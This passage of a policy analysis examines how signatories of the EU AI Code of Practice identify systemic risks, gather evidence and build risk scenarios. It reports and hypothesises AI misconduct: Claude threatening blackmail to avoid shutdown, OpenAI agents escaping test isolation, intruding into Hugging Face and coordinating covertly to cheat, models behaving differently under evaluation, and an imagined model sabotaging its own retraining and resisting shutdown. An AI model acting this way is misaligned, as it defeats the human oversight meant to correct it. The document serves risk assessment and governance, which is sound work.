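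If the signatory identifies the risk as systemic, the full analysis follows. Because the risk is not one of the four specified ones, Measure 4.1 allows the signatory to use acceptance criteria other than capability tiers if tiers are unsuitable. Tiers are probably unsuitable here, since no obvious level of capability marks the point at which a chatbot begins to damage its users' health.

If the signatory decides not to identify a risk as systemic, it still describes its identification process in the Model Report and continues to track incidents. A cluster of incidents could force it to reconsider.

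### What "could" means

The Measure sets no minimum number of candidate risks and no test for whether a risk "could" stem from a model. "Could" might mean conceivable, reasonably foreseeable or likely. A signatory that chose "likely", the strictest meaning, might list almost nothing beyond the four specified risks.

Critics have made the same complaint about the Code more generally. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, notes that the final text cut back the detail on what risk assessment should contain and relied more on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may hope that the market will reach a consensus, but sees "a lack of clarity" for now. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code gives too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into effective risk management.

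Recital (i) of the Chapter offers some help by calling for an interpretation in line with the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and for good faith where Appendix 1 is in doubt. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how a lawyer might approach this interpretation. It interprets Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for risk, through the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that gives a rule practical effect.

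By the same method, "could" fairly clearly sets a low bar for listing a risk, lower than the bar for identifying it as systemic. In ordinary English the word expresses possibility, not likelihood. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that the Code is officially published only in English, so no other language version can change this reading. The context supports it too, because the signatory filters the list in the third step. A signatory that demanded proof before listing a risk would be making the final decision without the analysis that the Measure requires. The legal definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a foreseeable risk should at least reach the list. The burden stays proportionate, because a signatory can dismiss a far-fetched candidate in a few lines.

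This reading also makes an empty open track hard to defend at the listing stage, because Appendix 1.1 names more than a dozen examples that signatories "will draw upon", and a signatory that listed none of them would not have drawn on them. The text does allow a signatory to consider all the examples and reject every one.

The precautionary principle in recital (g) applies where scientific data are lacking, so it bears on only part of that later decision. In the mental-health example, if a signatory accepts the graded reading but does not know whether newer models do more harm, the principle favours including the risk. It cannot resolve a dispute over what "specific" means, because that is a legal question.

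The recital says that signatories recognise the precautionary principle's "important role", but it does not set a rule for deciding which risks to include. If signatories applied the principle to every speculative harm, they would have too many risks to study any of them properly. It seems reasonable to include a risk despite missing data when there is a plausible mechanism and the model's reach is large. Risks to mental health would probably meet this test, although the Code does not require signatories to use it.

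### Risks that nobody has named

The five types of harm are so broad that almost any new danger would fit one of them. This breadth helps a signatory classify a risk once somebody has thought of it, but the procedure contains no step for discovering new risks.

A signatory could use Appendix 1.3 to discover risks. Taking one capability, one propensity and one contextual factor at a time gives 14 × 10 × 13 = 1,820 combinations. At ten minutes each, a team could go through them in about 300 hours. Most would yield nothing useful, but some might suggest dangers that the literature has not discussed. The Code does not call for this exercise, and its wording would let a signatory use the appendix merely to describe risks it already had in mind.

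Testing can also reveal new risks. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. This testing is part of the analysis of risks the signatory has already identified, so the signatory does not have to explore areas in which it has identified no risk. If a team studying cyber offence finds something unrelated, however, Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to take it into account the next time it compiles its list.

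Outside evidence is also biased towards known dangers. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks into the four specified risks and tested 18 models. Their dashboard gives a signatory useful evidence for the fixed track but none for the rest. Average scores can also hide problems within a known category, as the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted the worst results instead.

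The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report notes that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so tests before release can also miss risks. A signatory may therefore learn of some risks only after release, through incidents, complaints and usage data. That may be acceptable for harm that builds up gradually and that the company can still correct, but it is a bad way to learn of sudden, irreversible harm.

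### Risks from AI agents

AI agents are systems that use tools and take actions towards a goal over time, with limited human oversight. Many of the sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3 apply to them, including autonomous operation, long-horizon planning, tool use, and conflict or collusion with other AI systems.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe two experiments by the developer Anthropic that show how the procedure treats different agent failures differently. In one, its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These failures were hard to predict because the agent was competent at related tasks, but the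 harm was trivial and clearly not systemic.

In the other, Claude had access to a simulated company's emails and was instructed to advance a broad goal. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A signatory doesn't need the open track to deal with this behaviour, because resistance to human control falls under the specified risk of loss of control.

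The open track matters for agent risks that involve neither an attacker nor a loss of control. Suppose thousands of companies use purchasing agents built on the same model. A false report of a shortage appears, every agent places a large order within minutes, and the orders create a real shortage. Each agent has done roughly what its owner wanted, and each owner can still switch it off. The result could still threaten economic security, and it has most of the characteristics of a systemic risk, since it spreads through products built on the model, moves fast and cascades. Appendix 1.3 lists all the elements of this scenario, which are autonomy, tool use, mis-coordination and interaction between AI systems, but a signatory would still have to think of combining them.

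Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model runs inside a particular agent, with particular tools and in a particular environment. The Code partly addresses this. Recital (b) extends the assessment to other software and system architectures that are reasonably foreseeable, and evaluations must match the expected context of use, including tool access. Signatories must also make it easier for companies that build on their models to report serious incidents.

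But the Code binds only its signatories. In the example of the purchasing agents, the companies that built or used them would notice the surge in orders first, and the Code does not oblige them to tell the model's developer. Recital (e) mentions agreements to share such information, but lets the companies decide whether to make them.

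## Evidence that does not depend on one model

Some of the evidence in a risk assessment comes from outside the model under review and is relevant to every advanced model. Examples include how hard it is for an untrained person to grow a virus, what attackers already do with AI tools, and how fast computing costs are falling. Measure 3.1 of the Code requires signatories to gather such "model-independent information" for each systemic risk they have identified, searching as widely and deeply as the risk warrants.

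Samwald and colleagues define the term as data, research and other information that is "not tied to a specific model" and helps a signatory assess and mitigate risk across several models. The definition makes sense only as a description of what the information is useful for, so a finding from one model qualifies if it is informative about other models. A literal reading would exclude a great deal, because almost every experiment or accident involves a particular model. It would also conflict with the Measure's own list of methods, which includes analyses of competitors' models and reviews of past incidents.

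On this reading, the category overlaps with information about "similar models", which a signatory must also consider when it lists risks. The overlap is mostly harmless because both kinds of information feed into the list and the modelling, but the Code treats them differently in two ways. Measure 3.1 imposes a general duty to search for evidence in this category, whereas the Code requires an active search about similar models only for serious incidents. The Code also lists a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of a reason to reassess the Framework or update the Model Report, but does not explicitly list other outside evidence.

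The Measure lists eight methods. They are examples, so a signatory may leave some out and add others.

### Published research and a laboratory trial

A signatory can use web searches, including open-source intelligence methods (collecting and cross-checking public material), to learn what is happening now, such as which tools criminals discuss or what a newly released model can do. The main danger is counting the same source twice. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on a technical report that OpenAI had released the same day, so the article and the report are not separate confirmations.

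Literature reviews show what researchers have established about how a harm could happen, but they lag behind the technology and are only as reliable as the studies they cover. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that both the theories of how AI might increase biological risk and the tests of those theories were uncertain, and called for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and were short or had no more than ten participants.

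Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with such models blocked. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests.

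The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this result fell just short of statistical significance. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

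These figures do not rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on the core sequence was 1.32 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% baseline, that range gives success rates of roughly 4.5% to 15.5%. A signatory could cite the headline result as evidence of no effect, or the top of the range as evidence that AI more than doubles success. The top of the range is the safer figure for setting a safety margin.

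Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The trial therefore provides little evidence about skilled attackers or people who are good at getting help from AI.

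### When the trial used somebody else's model

The trial is hard to classify under the definition because it used particular companies' models. For a signatory such as Mistral AI, it is evidence about competitors' models. Even for the three companies whose models were used, it does not show how much any one model contributed, because participants could switch freely between them.

If one developer instead published a trial of its own model alone, a competitor could use some parts of it more readily than others. The success rate of the group without AI does not depend on any model, so any signatory can use it as a baseline. The obstacles that participants met are only partly relevant to other models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who tried to assemble DNA often received incorrect sequences from the models, a weakness that a better model may not share. But both groups rated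 YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading, and that is probably true whichever model they use. The measured effect of the AI applies to the competitor's model only if the two models are similar.

A competitor could therefore use such a trial as model-independent information, but it would still have to run its own tests, because Measure 3.2 requires signatories to evaluate their own models.

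### Competitors' models

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI models with people who had none, so it did not measure what a new model adds to those already on the market. Market analyses address this by examining what people can do with the existing models. A signatory needs this information to judge what its own model adds and whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models.

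The public dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues is one starting point. In its CBRN category, where a higher score means safer behaviour, developers range from 85.7 for Anthropic to 9.4 for Mistral. A person refused by one model may get an answer from another. Such scores need care because models may have seen public test questions in training. Emmerson and colleagues excluded answers to the original questions from their scores and used reworded versions and simulated situations instead. They also acknowledge that the benchmarks cover some risks better than others.

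Comparing a model with its competitors can mislead even when the data are good. If ten developers sell equally helpful models, removing any one of them changes nothing for an attacker, so each developer could report that its model adds no risk, even though the ten together might have doubled the attacker's chances. Appendix 1.4 refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" but does not specify the baseline. It is sensible to report comparisons with both a world without AI models and the models already available.

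### Why training data is on the list

Measure 3.1 also lists reviews of training data, for example to look for signs of "data poisoning", in which someone plants material in the data to change how a model behaves. This is an odd item on a list of evidence not tied to a model, since training data is specific to the models trained on it.

The Code most plausibly counts reviews of training data as model-independent because developers often reuse data. If a family of models is trained on the same text, a planted passage affects all of them, and a review informs the assessment of each. A review can also take place before any model exists. But this reading stretches the definition, and the Code also uses the check for a different purpose: Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to check training data for tampering to protect against sabotage by insiders.

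In practice the double listing adds little work, because one review can serve both purposes. For risk analysis, a signatory could look beyond sabotage, for example at how much the data contains about pathogens or software exploits. Finding nothing proves little in either case, because data sets for large models are too big for people to read and a competent saboteur would make the planted text look ordinary.

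### Incident records

Records of past incidents are the most concrete evidence available because they show which harms have already happened and through what chain of events. They are much less reliable for estimating how often harms occur. If a database records 40 incidents in one year and 80 in the next, while the number of users grows from 100 million to 300 million, the rate per million users falls by a third, from 0.40 to 0.27. The count might also have doubled only because journalists became more interested in AI.

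The systems for collecting this evidence are immature. Christoph (2026) points out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that aviation and drug regulators use incident data to revise their safety tests, but no working system yet does this for AI evaluations across the industry. The Commission's draft guidance on incident reports is meant to align with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. But in February 2026, when Christoph was writing, the criteria for a serious incident were still partly unspecified, which made counts from different companies hard to compare.

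The Code's reporting rules limit what signatories can learn from each other. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, not to other developers, and the Office must respect confidentiality. They must include near misses in a report only where these form a pattern connected to a serious incident. The AI Office can share what it learns, but the Code does not oblige it to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

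A 2026 incident shows that such evidence is valuable but can arrive late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

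According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first left a message for other agents in a shared software service on 12 May. In late May, a team at the company noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The detailed account came on 26 August. Axios reported that it showed OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs. Another developer searching incident records in June, when the information would probably have been most useful, would have found no trace of the problem.

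The incident gives OpenAI evidence about its own model. The company found that unauthorised communication between agents, and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment, became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Those rates are specific to how OpenAI trained the model, so other providers cannot assume that their own models behave the same way. Even OpenAI has to infer whether the findings apply to the models it sells.

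The conditions that led to the incident are relevant to other developers too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from that group. Any developer that gives persistent agents impossible tasks, with no acceptable way to give up, can check whether its agents look for forbidden routes. Developers can also check any shared service that supposedly isolated agents can all reach. In these respects the incident is model-independent information under Measure 3.1.

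OpenAI adds that many other models, including open-source ones, will "soon reach comparable capabilities". The company has an interest in presenting the incident as a problem for the whole industry, and its forecast covers only capabilities. The incident also depended on propensities, and OpenAI offers no evidence that other developers' models share them.

Three outside researchers provided a partial check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their inquiry, for which they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and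 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) post on the findings. OpenAI chose those dates, which exclude the weeks in which the behaviour developed. The inquiry gives other signatories better evidence than a company's own account would, but it depended on OpenAI agreeing to let the researchers in.

Whether another signatory has to reopen its assessment depends on the reasoning in that assessment. If the signatory judged loss of control acceptable in its Model Report because its agents work in isolated environments, the incident undermines that argument, and the signatory should check whether its own isolation would have held. If its model has no access to tools, the incident changes little. A signatory might argue that its model is not "similar" to OpenAI's because it lacks the same propensities. That would remove one explicit reason for an update, but the signatory would still have to consider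 the incident as historical incident data under Measure 3.1.

### Forecasts, experts and the public

The remaining methods rely on judgement about things nobody has yet observed. Forecasts of trends, such as growth in computing power or algorithmic efficiency, help a signatory estimate when a dangerous ability will arrive or become cheap. Errors in the estimated trend grow quickly. Algorithms that double in efficiency every 8 months improve 64-fold in four years, compared with eightfold if they double every 16 months.

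Expert panels and interviews can address questions for which no data exist, such as how much a given AI ability would raise the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting on the annual probability, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists in a test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that sell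 synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study came out.

Experts made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before they were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. "Uplift" here means how much a model improves on what people could do without it. The participants were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

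| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their predictions were furthest from the result. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasters in general predict better than specialists. The results are stronger evidence that both groups can be badly wrong about the same thing.

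Together the two surveys show that a model may score highly on a knowledge test years earlier than experts expect and still give novices little practical help. Participants in the trial could use models including o3, which had matched the virologists. A signatory that adopted the 1.5% figure once its model passed the test would be assuming that test scores indicate real danger, which the trial gives reason to doubt, at least for novices. When Parry and colleagues asked about the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, the median answer before the trial results was again 0.3%, although o3 had already met the condition that had raised the earlier estimate to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

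Lay interviews, surveys and community consultations show how people use a model and how it affects them, which laboratory experts may not know. They suit risks such as the mental-health effects of chatbots, but work poorly for harms that people cannot see, including the hidden influence involved in harmful manipulation. Opinions can also reflect expectation more than experience. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had helped. A survey of people who had never used the tools would have exaggerated their value.

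### Where the evidence enters the assessment

Measure 3.1 belongs to the analysis stage, but the signatory already needs its results when it compiles the list of risks in the previous stage. The Code deals with this by allowing the parts of the analysis to overlap and repeat. In practice a signatory would make a broad search before it draws up the list and a deeper one for each risk that it identifies. The evidence then feeds into most of the later work:

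| Part of the assessment | Role of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Framework (Measure 1.1) | Aggregate forecasts and surveys may support estimates of when a model will pass the highest risk tier reached so far |
| List of candidate risks (2.1) | The signatory must take it into account |
| Model evaluations (3.2) | It must inform how the signatory designs the tests |
| Risk modelling (3.3) and estimates (3.4) | The signatory must take it into account |
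| Deciding whether risks are acceptable (4.1) | The signatory must take it into account |

The link between this evidence and model evaluations is the easiest to overlook. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a test of written biological knowledge is a poor guide to whether a novice will succeed in a laboratory. A signatory that knows this would add tests closer to the practical work, such as whether its model can spot a mistake in a photograph of an experiment or produce a correct DNA sequence. The 6.6% of people in the trial who succeeded without AI can also serve as a starting figure for an estimate.

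The Code requires a signatory to take the evidence into account in these tasks but doesn't say how much weight to give it. The signatory could therefore read the trial, note it in its records and make no change, if it could explain why.

### Rare events, disagreement and age

For the most severe risks, there is almost no historical base rate from which to start an estimate, and waiting for one doesn't help much. If the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is about 94%. If the annual chance is five times higher, at 1.5%, the chance of seeing none is still about 74%. Because 20 years without such an epidemic would barely help distinguish the two rates, a signatory has to build its estimate from smaller steps that researchers can observe more often, such as success at a laboratory task.

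Experts can only partly fill the gap, because they disagree widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of answers about the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Reporting only the median of 0.3% would hide this disagreement. After the participants learned the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The range narrowed considerably, but some of this agreement may reflect conformity rather than greater accuracy, because the participants had also seen one another's forecasts.

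Some evidence also goes out of date faster than other evidence. The newest model in the trial by Hong and colleagues was six months old when they published in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The effect they measured is probably no longer a good estimate of how much current models can help a novice. The success rate without AI should stay useful for longer, but the researchers had to block AI summaries in ordinary search engines to measure it, so it may become artificial too. Expert predictions about when AI will gain an ability can be out of date even before they are published, as the virology test showed.

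Once stronger models are available, a signatory that still relied on the 2025 trial would have weak support for calling its biological risk acceptable. The Code sets no expiry date for evidence, but its examples of reasons to update a Model Report include developments that suggest the assessment is materially inaccurate. A new trial that found a much larger effect would be a clear example. When Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

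## Building a systemic risk scenario

Once a signatory has identified the systemic risks its model poses, it must describe how each one could happen. Measure 2.2 of the Code requires, in a single sentence, "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each identified risk, and their number and level of detail must also be appropriate. The Code's glossary (Samwald et al.) defines such a scenario as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise" and refers back to Measure 2.2 for more.

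Under this wording, the model must contribute to the harm, so a story about election interference in which it plays no part does not qualify. Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is only a minimum. Scenarios must therefore be appropriate in more than number and detail, and ten detailed scenarios about the same kind of attacker could still fall short.

The Code does not list what a scenario must contain. It leaves open whether a signatory has to describe an attacker, identify the victims or follow events until somebody suffers harm.

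A systemic risk scenario describes a chain of events in the world, and the model's response is only one of them. AI testers use "scenario" in another sense. Emmerson and colleagues, for example, turn a test question into a scenario by giving the AI an invented name and role and rewriting the question as a message that a user might plausibly type. This tests how a model responds to one request.

### Three questions from risk analysis

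Other industries have long had to describe accidents that have not happened yet. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew many of their examples from nuclear power. They argue that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario. If s stands for a scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage, the risk is the full set of these triplets:

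R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Under this definition, the risk is the whole list, and no single number can replace it. Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject the common formula "probability times consequence". For example, the formula gives €100,000 both for a scenario with a 10% chance of causing €1 million of damage and for one with a 0.1% chance of causing €100 million, but only the second could ruin a medium-sized company. A 2025 paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, still describes risk through the probability and consequences of failure scenarios.

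Under the Code, scenarios (Measure 2.2) answer the first of the three questions, and the risk estimate (Measure 3.4) answers the other two. A scenario therefore does not need its own probability, but it must end in some harm, because otherwise the signatory would have no severity to estimate.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the source does damage. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a large liner is much less risky than crossing it in a rowing boat because the liner is a safeguard. In these terms, the capabilities and propensities in the Code's Appendix 1.3 are hazards. If the hazard is a highly persuasive model, for example, the scenario has to explain how persuasion leads to harm despite the safeguards.

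### What to put in a scenario

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advises analysts to first describe clearly the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes well. A risk scenario departs from the as-planned scenario at an initiating event and continues to an end state. For a chatbot during a referendum, the as-planned scenario might be that voters ask about the proposal and get accurate answers, and campaigns use the model to draft leaflets under their own names.

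Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work on AI directly. They sort cyber-attacks by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Combined with the older work, this suggests five elements for a scenario under the Code:

- The actor or the model behaviour that drives events. For a person or group, this means their purpose, skill, money and time.
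- The starting conditions, such as the version of the model, its tools and safeguards, and the circumstances that make the harm possible.
- The steps from the initiating event to the end state, with the model's contribution to each.
- The people harmed, how many there are and what happens to them.
- The existing defences, and the reason they might fail.

The Code contains a good example of how to describe an actor, although it is in the rules on protecting models from theft. The glossary defines "non-state external threats" as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to their target. An evaluator could work out what such a group can do from this definition, but not from a phrase like "sophisticated attackers".

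### Neighbouring terms

Suppose a political consultancy uses a model to persuade supporters of one side in a referendum to stay at home. The Code has several terms that could apply to some part of this example:

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | One of the five broad kinds of harm in Appendix 1.1 | Risk to society as a whole |
| Identified systemic risk | A risk on the signatory's final list | Harmful manipulation |
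| Scenario | One way in which the risk might materialise | The consultancy's operation, told from start to finish |
| Risk model | The pathways to harm, including how steps depend on each other | Fake accounts must survive the platform's checks before any conversation can start; if they don't, the consultancy may switch to phone calls |
| Estimate | The probability and severity of the harm | "Unlikely", with "high" impact |
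| Tier | A level of risk, defined at least by model capabilities, that the signatory sets in its Framework | The model persuades people in long conversations better than trained campaigners do |

Scenarios and tiers can both mention persuasion, but a tier describes the model and must be measurable. A model can reach a persuasion tier in a laboratory without anyone trying to influence a vote, and a skilled consultancy might influence a vote with a model below that tier. Murray and colleagues criticise developers' safety frameworks because the frameworks' thresholds measure capabilities, which are only the source of a risk, and leave out what attackers do and whom they target.

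A scenario and a risk model are harder to tell apart, because a detailed scenario already describes one pathway. The distinction has some legal weight because the Code sets a higher standard for modelling. A signatory that only wrote good scenarios would not meet Measure 3.3.

### A manipulation scenario, first too vague and then usable

A signatory might write: "A malicious actor uses the model to spread disinformation and undermine an election."

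This sentence includes an actor and a harm, but it is too vague to be of much use. An evaluator would not know whether to test public posts or private conversations, or how skilled an actor to assume. People spread disinformation without AI, and the sentence leaves out what the model adds. "Undermine" could mean anything from a few hundred misled voters to an overturned result. Because the targets are not identified, the sentence might even describe something outside the specified risk.

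A usable scenario, with invented figures, could involve a political consultancy with eight staff and a budget of €300,000. The staff can run campaigns and write simple software, but they are not AI researchers. Their client wants a referendum in a medium-sized member state to fail. Pollsters expect three million people to vote and put "yes" ahead by half a percentage point. The consultancy buys access to the model through a reseller and describes its work as market research. The model is fluent in the national language and retains information from earlier conversations. Its safeguards block explicit requests for covert political propaganda, but not requests that look like ordinary customer contact.

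Ten weeks before the vote, the model uses invented identities to start private chats with "yes" supporters from local online groups. Over several conversations it learns what worries each person and suggests that the result is already certain or that the vote will change nothing. It never discloses that it is an AI or who is paying for the campaign. Enough people stay at home for "no" to win by a few thousand votes. A month later journalists uncover the operation, and nobody can establish whether the result was genuine. The victims are the people it deceived and the rest of the electorate, who can no longer trust the outcome.

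Several defences could prevent this harm. The developer monitors how customers use the model, online platforms remove fake accounts, and journalists and electoral authorities investigate. Hacker and colleagues point out that harmful manipulation partly overlaps with the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk, so the largest platforms already have to assess similar dangers. In the scenario these defences are too slow because the conversations are private, no two are alike, and the vote is only ten weeks away.

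The scenario's figures can be used to check what the model contributes. Half a percentage point of three million is 15,000 votes. If one person in 20 is persuaded to stay at home, the consultancy must reach 300,000 people. A human campaigner who took on 30 new people a day for 70 days would reach 2,100, so the job would need about 140 campaigners, but the consultancy has eight staff. Murray and colleagues distinguish between AI that makes an attack better and AI that makes it possible to attack more often. This scenario depends mainly on AI making it possible to reach more people. The scenario would fail if evaluators found that the model persuaded only one person in 1,000, because the consultancy would then have to reach 15 million people, five times the number of voters.

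### Loss of control, where nobody intends harm

In a loss-of-control scenario, the model's own behaviour drives events, and its propensities take the place of a person's motive. The Code lists possible sources of this risk, such as deception and resistance to changes in goals, but does not link them in a sequence of events.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which analyses how well benchmarks cover the Code's risks, had to fill this gap with a structured exercise among its own experts. They linked loss of control to a group of advanced capabilities for acting independently, and judged that the risk escalates dramatically if a model can copy or improve itself and contribute to AI research. A signatory can use these findings to decide which sources of risk to look for, but a scenario also needs the order of events and what the people involved do in the meantime.

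For example, suppose a signatory uses its newest model to help train the next version. Thousands of copies select training data and write code, and human reviewers check 1% of the changes. The model has a slight tendency to resist changes to its goals. Customers complain that it ignores instructions to stop long tasks, so the company decides to train this behaviour out. Some of the copies preparing the data remove the examples that would correct the behaviour, which looks like routine cleaning to the reviewers. The new version recognises the company's tests and stops when told to during them, so it passes.

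Other companies then build the new version into payment and logistics software. Months later a fault occurs and operators try to halt the software, but it finds ways to continue its tasks. The developer's next attempt at retraining fails for the same reason as the first. Withdrawing the model would stop services that thousands of firms depend on. By this point humans can no longer reliably modify the model or shut it down, which is how the Code defines the risk, and failed payments and missing deliveries are harming people. A scenario that ended when the model first resisted retraining would give the signatory no damage to assess.

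Most of the five elements carry over easily to loss of control, but the actor does not. Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for all four specified risks partly because each involves an actor. Loss of control involves one only if the model counts as the actor, and a model has no budget, experience or motive that an analyst could look up. The closest equivalent is how often the behaviour occurs. Even a rare tendency can matter a great deal when a company uses the model on a large scale. If the model interferes with its training in one task out of 100,000, and its copies complete two million tasks a day, it interferes about 20 times a day.

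A loss of control scenario also can't be compared with a world without AI. Murray and colleagues normally estimate a risk first without language models and then with them, and they acknowledge that this applies differently to loss of control. They have tested their method in depth only on cyber offence, so it gives a signatory less support here.

The defences are also less independent than in the referendum scenario, where the platform's checks work the same way whichever model the consultancy uses. Here the model helps produce the data and code that its overseers rely on. If the company uses another copy of the model as a reviewer, the same tendency could compromise both the work and the review.

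A signatory needs a loss of control scenario even if its model has never shown any resistance to retraining, because loss of control is on every signatory's list and the definition requires only a description of how the risk "might" materialise. The lack of observed resistance would be a reason to estimate a low probability. The signatory can state a propensity to resist retraining as an assumption in the scenario, so that evaluators know what to look for.

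### How much detail is enough

Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off in how finely to divide a scenario into steps. Smaller steps are easier for experts to estimate, show which step an attacker finds hardest, and can correspond to particular benchmarks. But a signatory that spells out one route in detail will miss others that an expert judging the outcome as a whole might have allowed for. More detail also takes more work. Their rule of thumb is to keep dividing a step until an expert can estimate it, and to leave out anything the harm does not require. In the referendum scenario, that means including the consultancy's size, because it limits what people could do without the model, but leaving out the country's name.

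Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less likely that events will match it exactly. The probability that a consultancy with exactly eight staff will target a referendum exactly ten weeks before the vote is close to zero, and a signatory that reported this figure as the risk would badly understate it. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this problem by treating scenarios as categories. Their "pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. If the referendum scenario represents 20 distinct variants, each with a 0.2% chance of happening in a year, the chance for the category is about 4%. A signatory should therefore state which category each scenario represents and ensure that categories do not overlap, to avoid counting an event twice.

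### How a signatory could defend its selection

No list of scenarios can be complete. Critics of a major study of nuclear reactor safety complained that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest. We always have one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, because otherwise it would be on the list.

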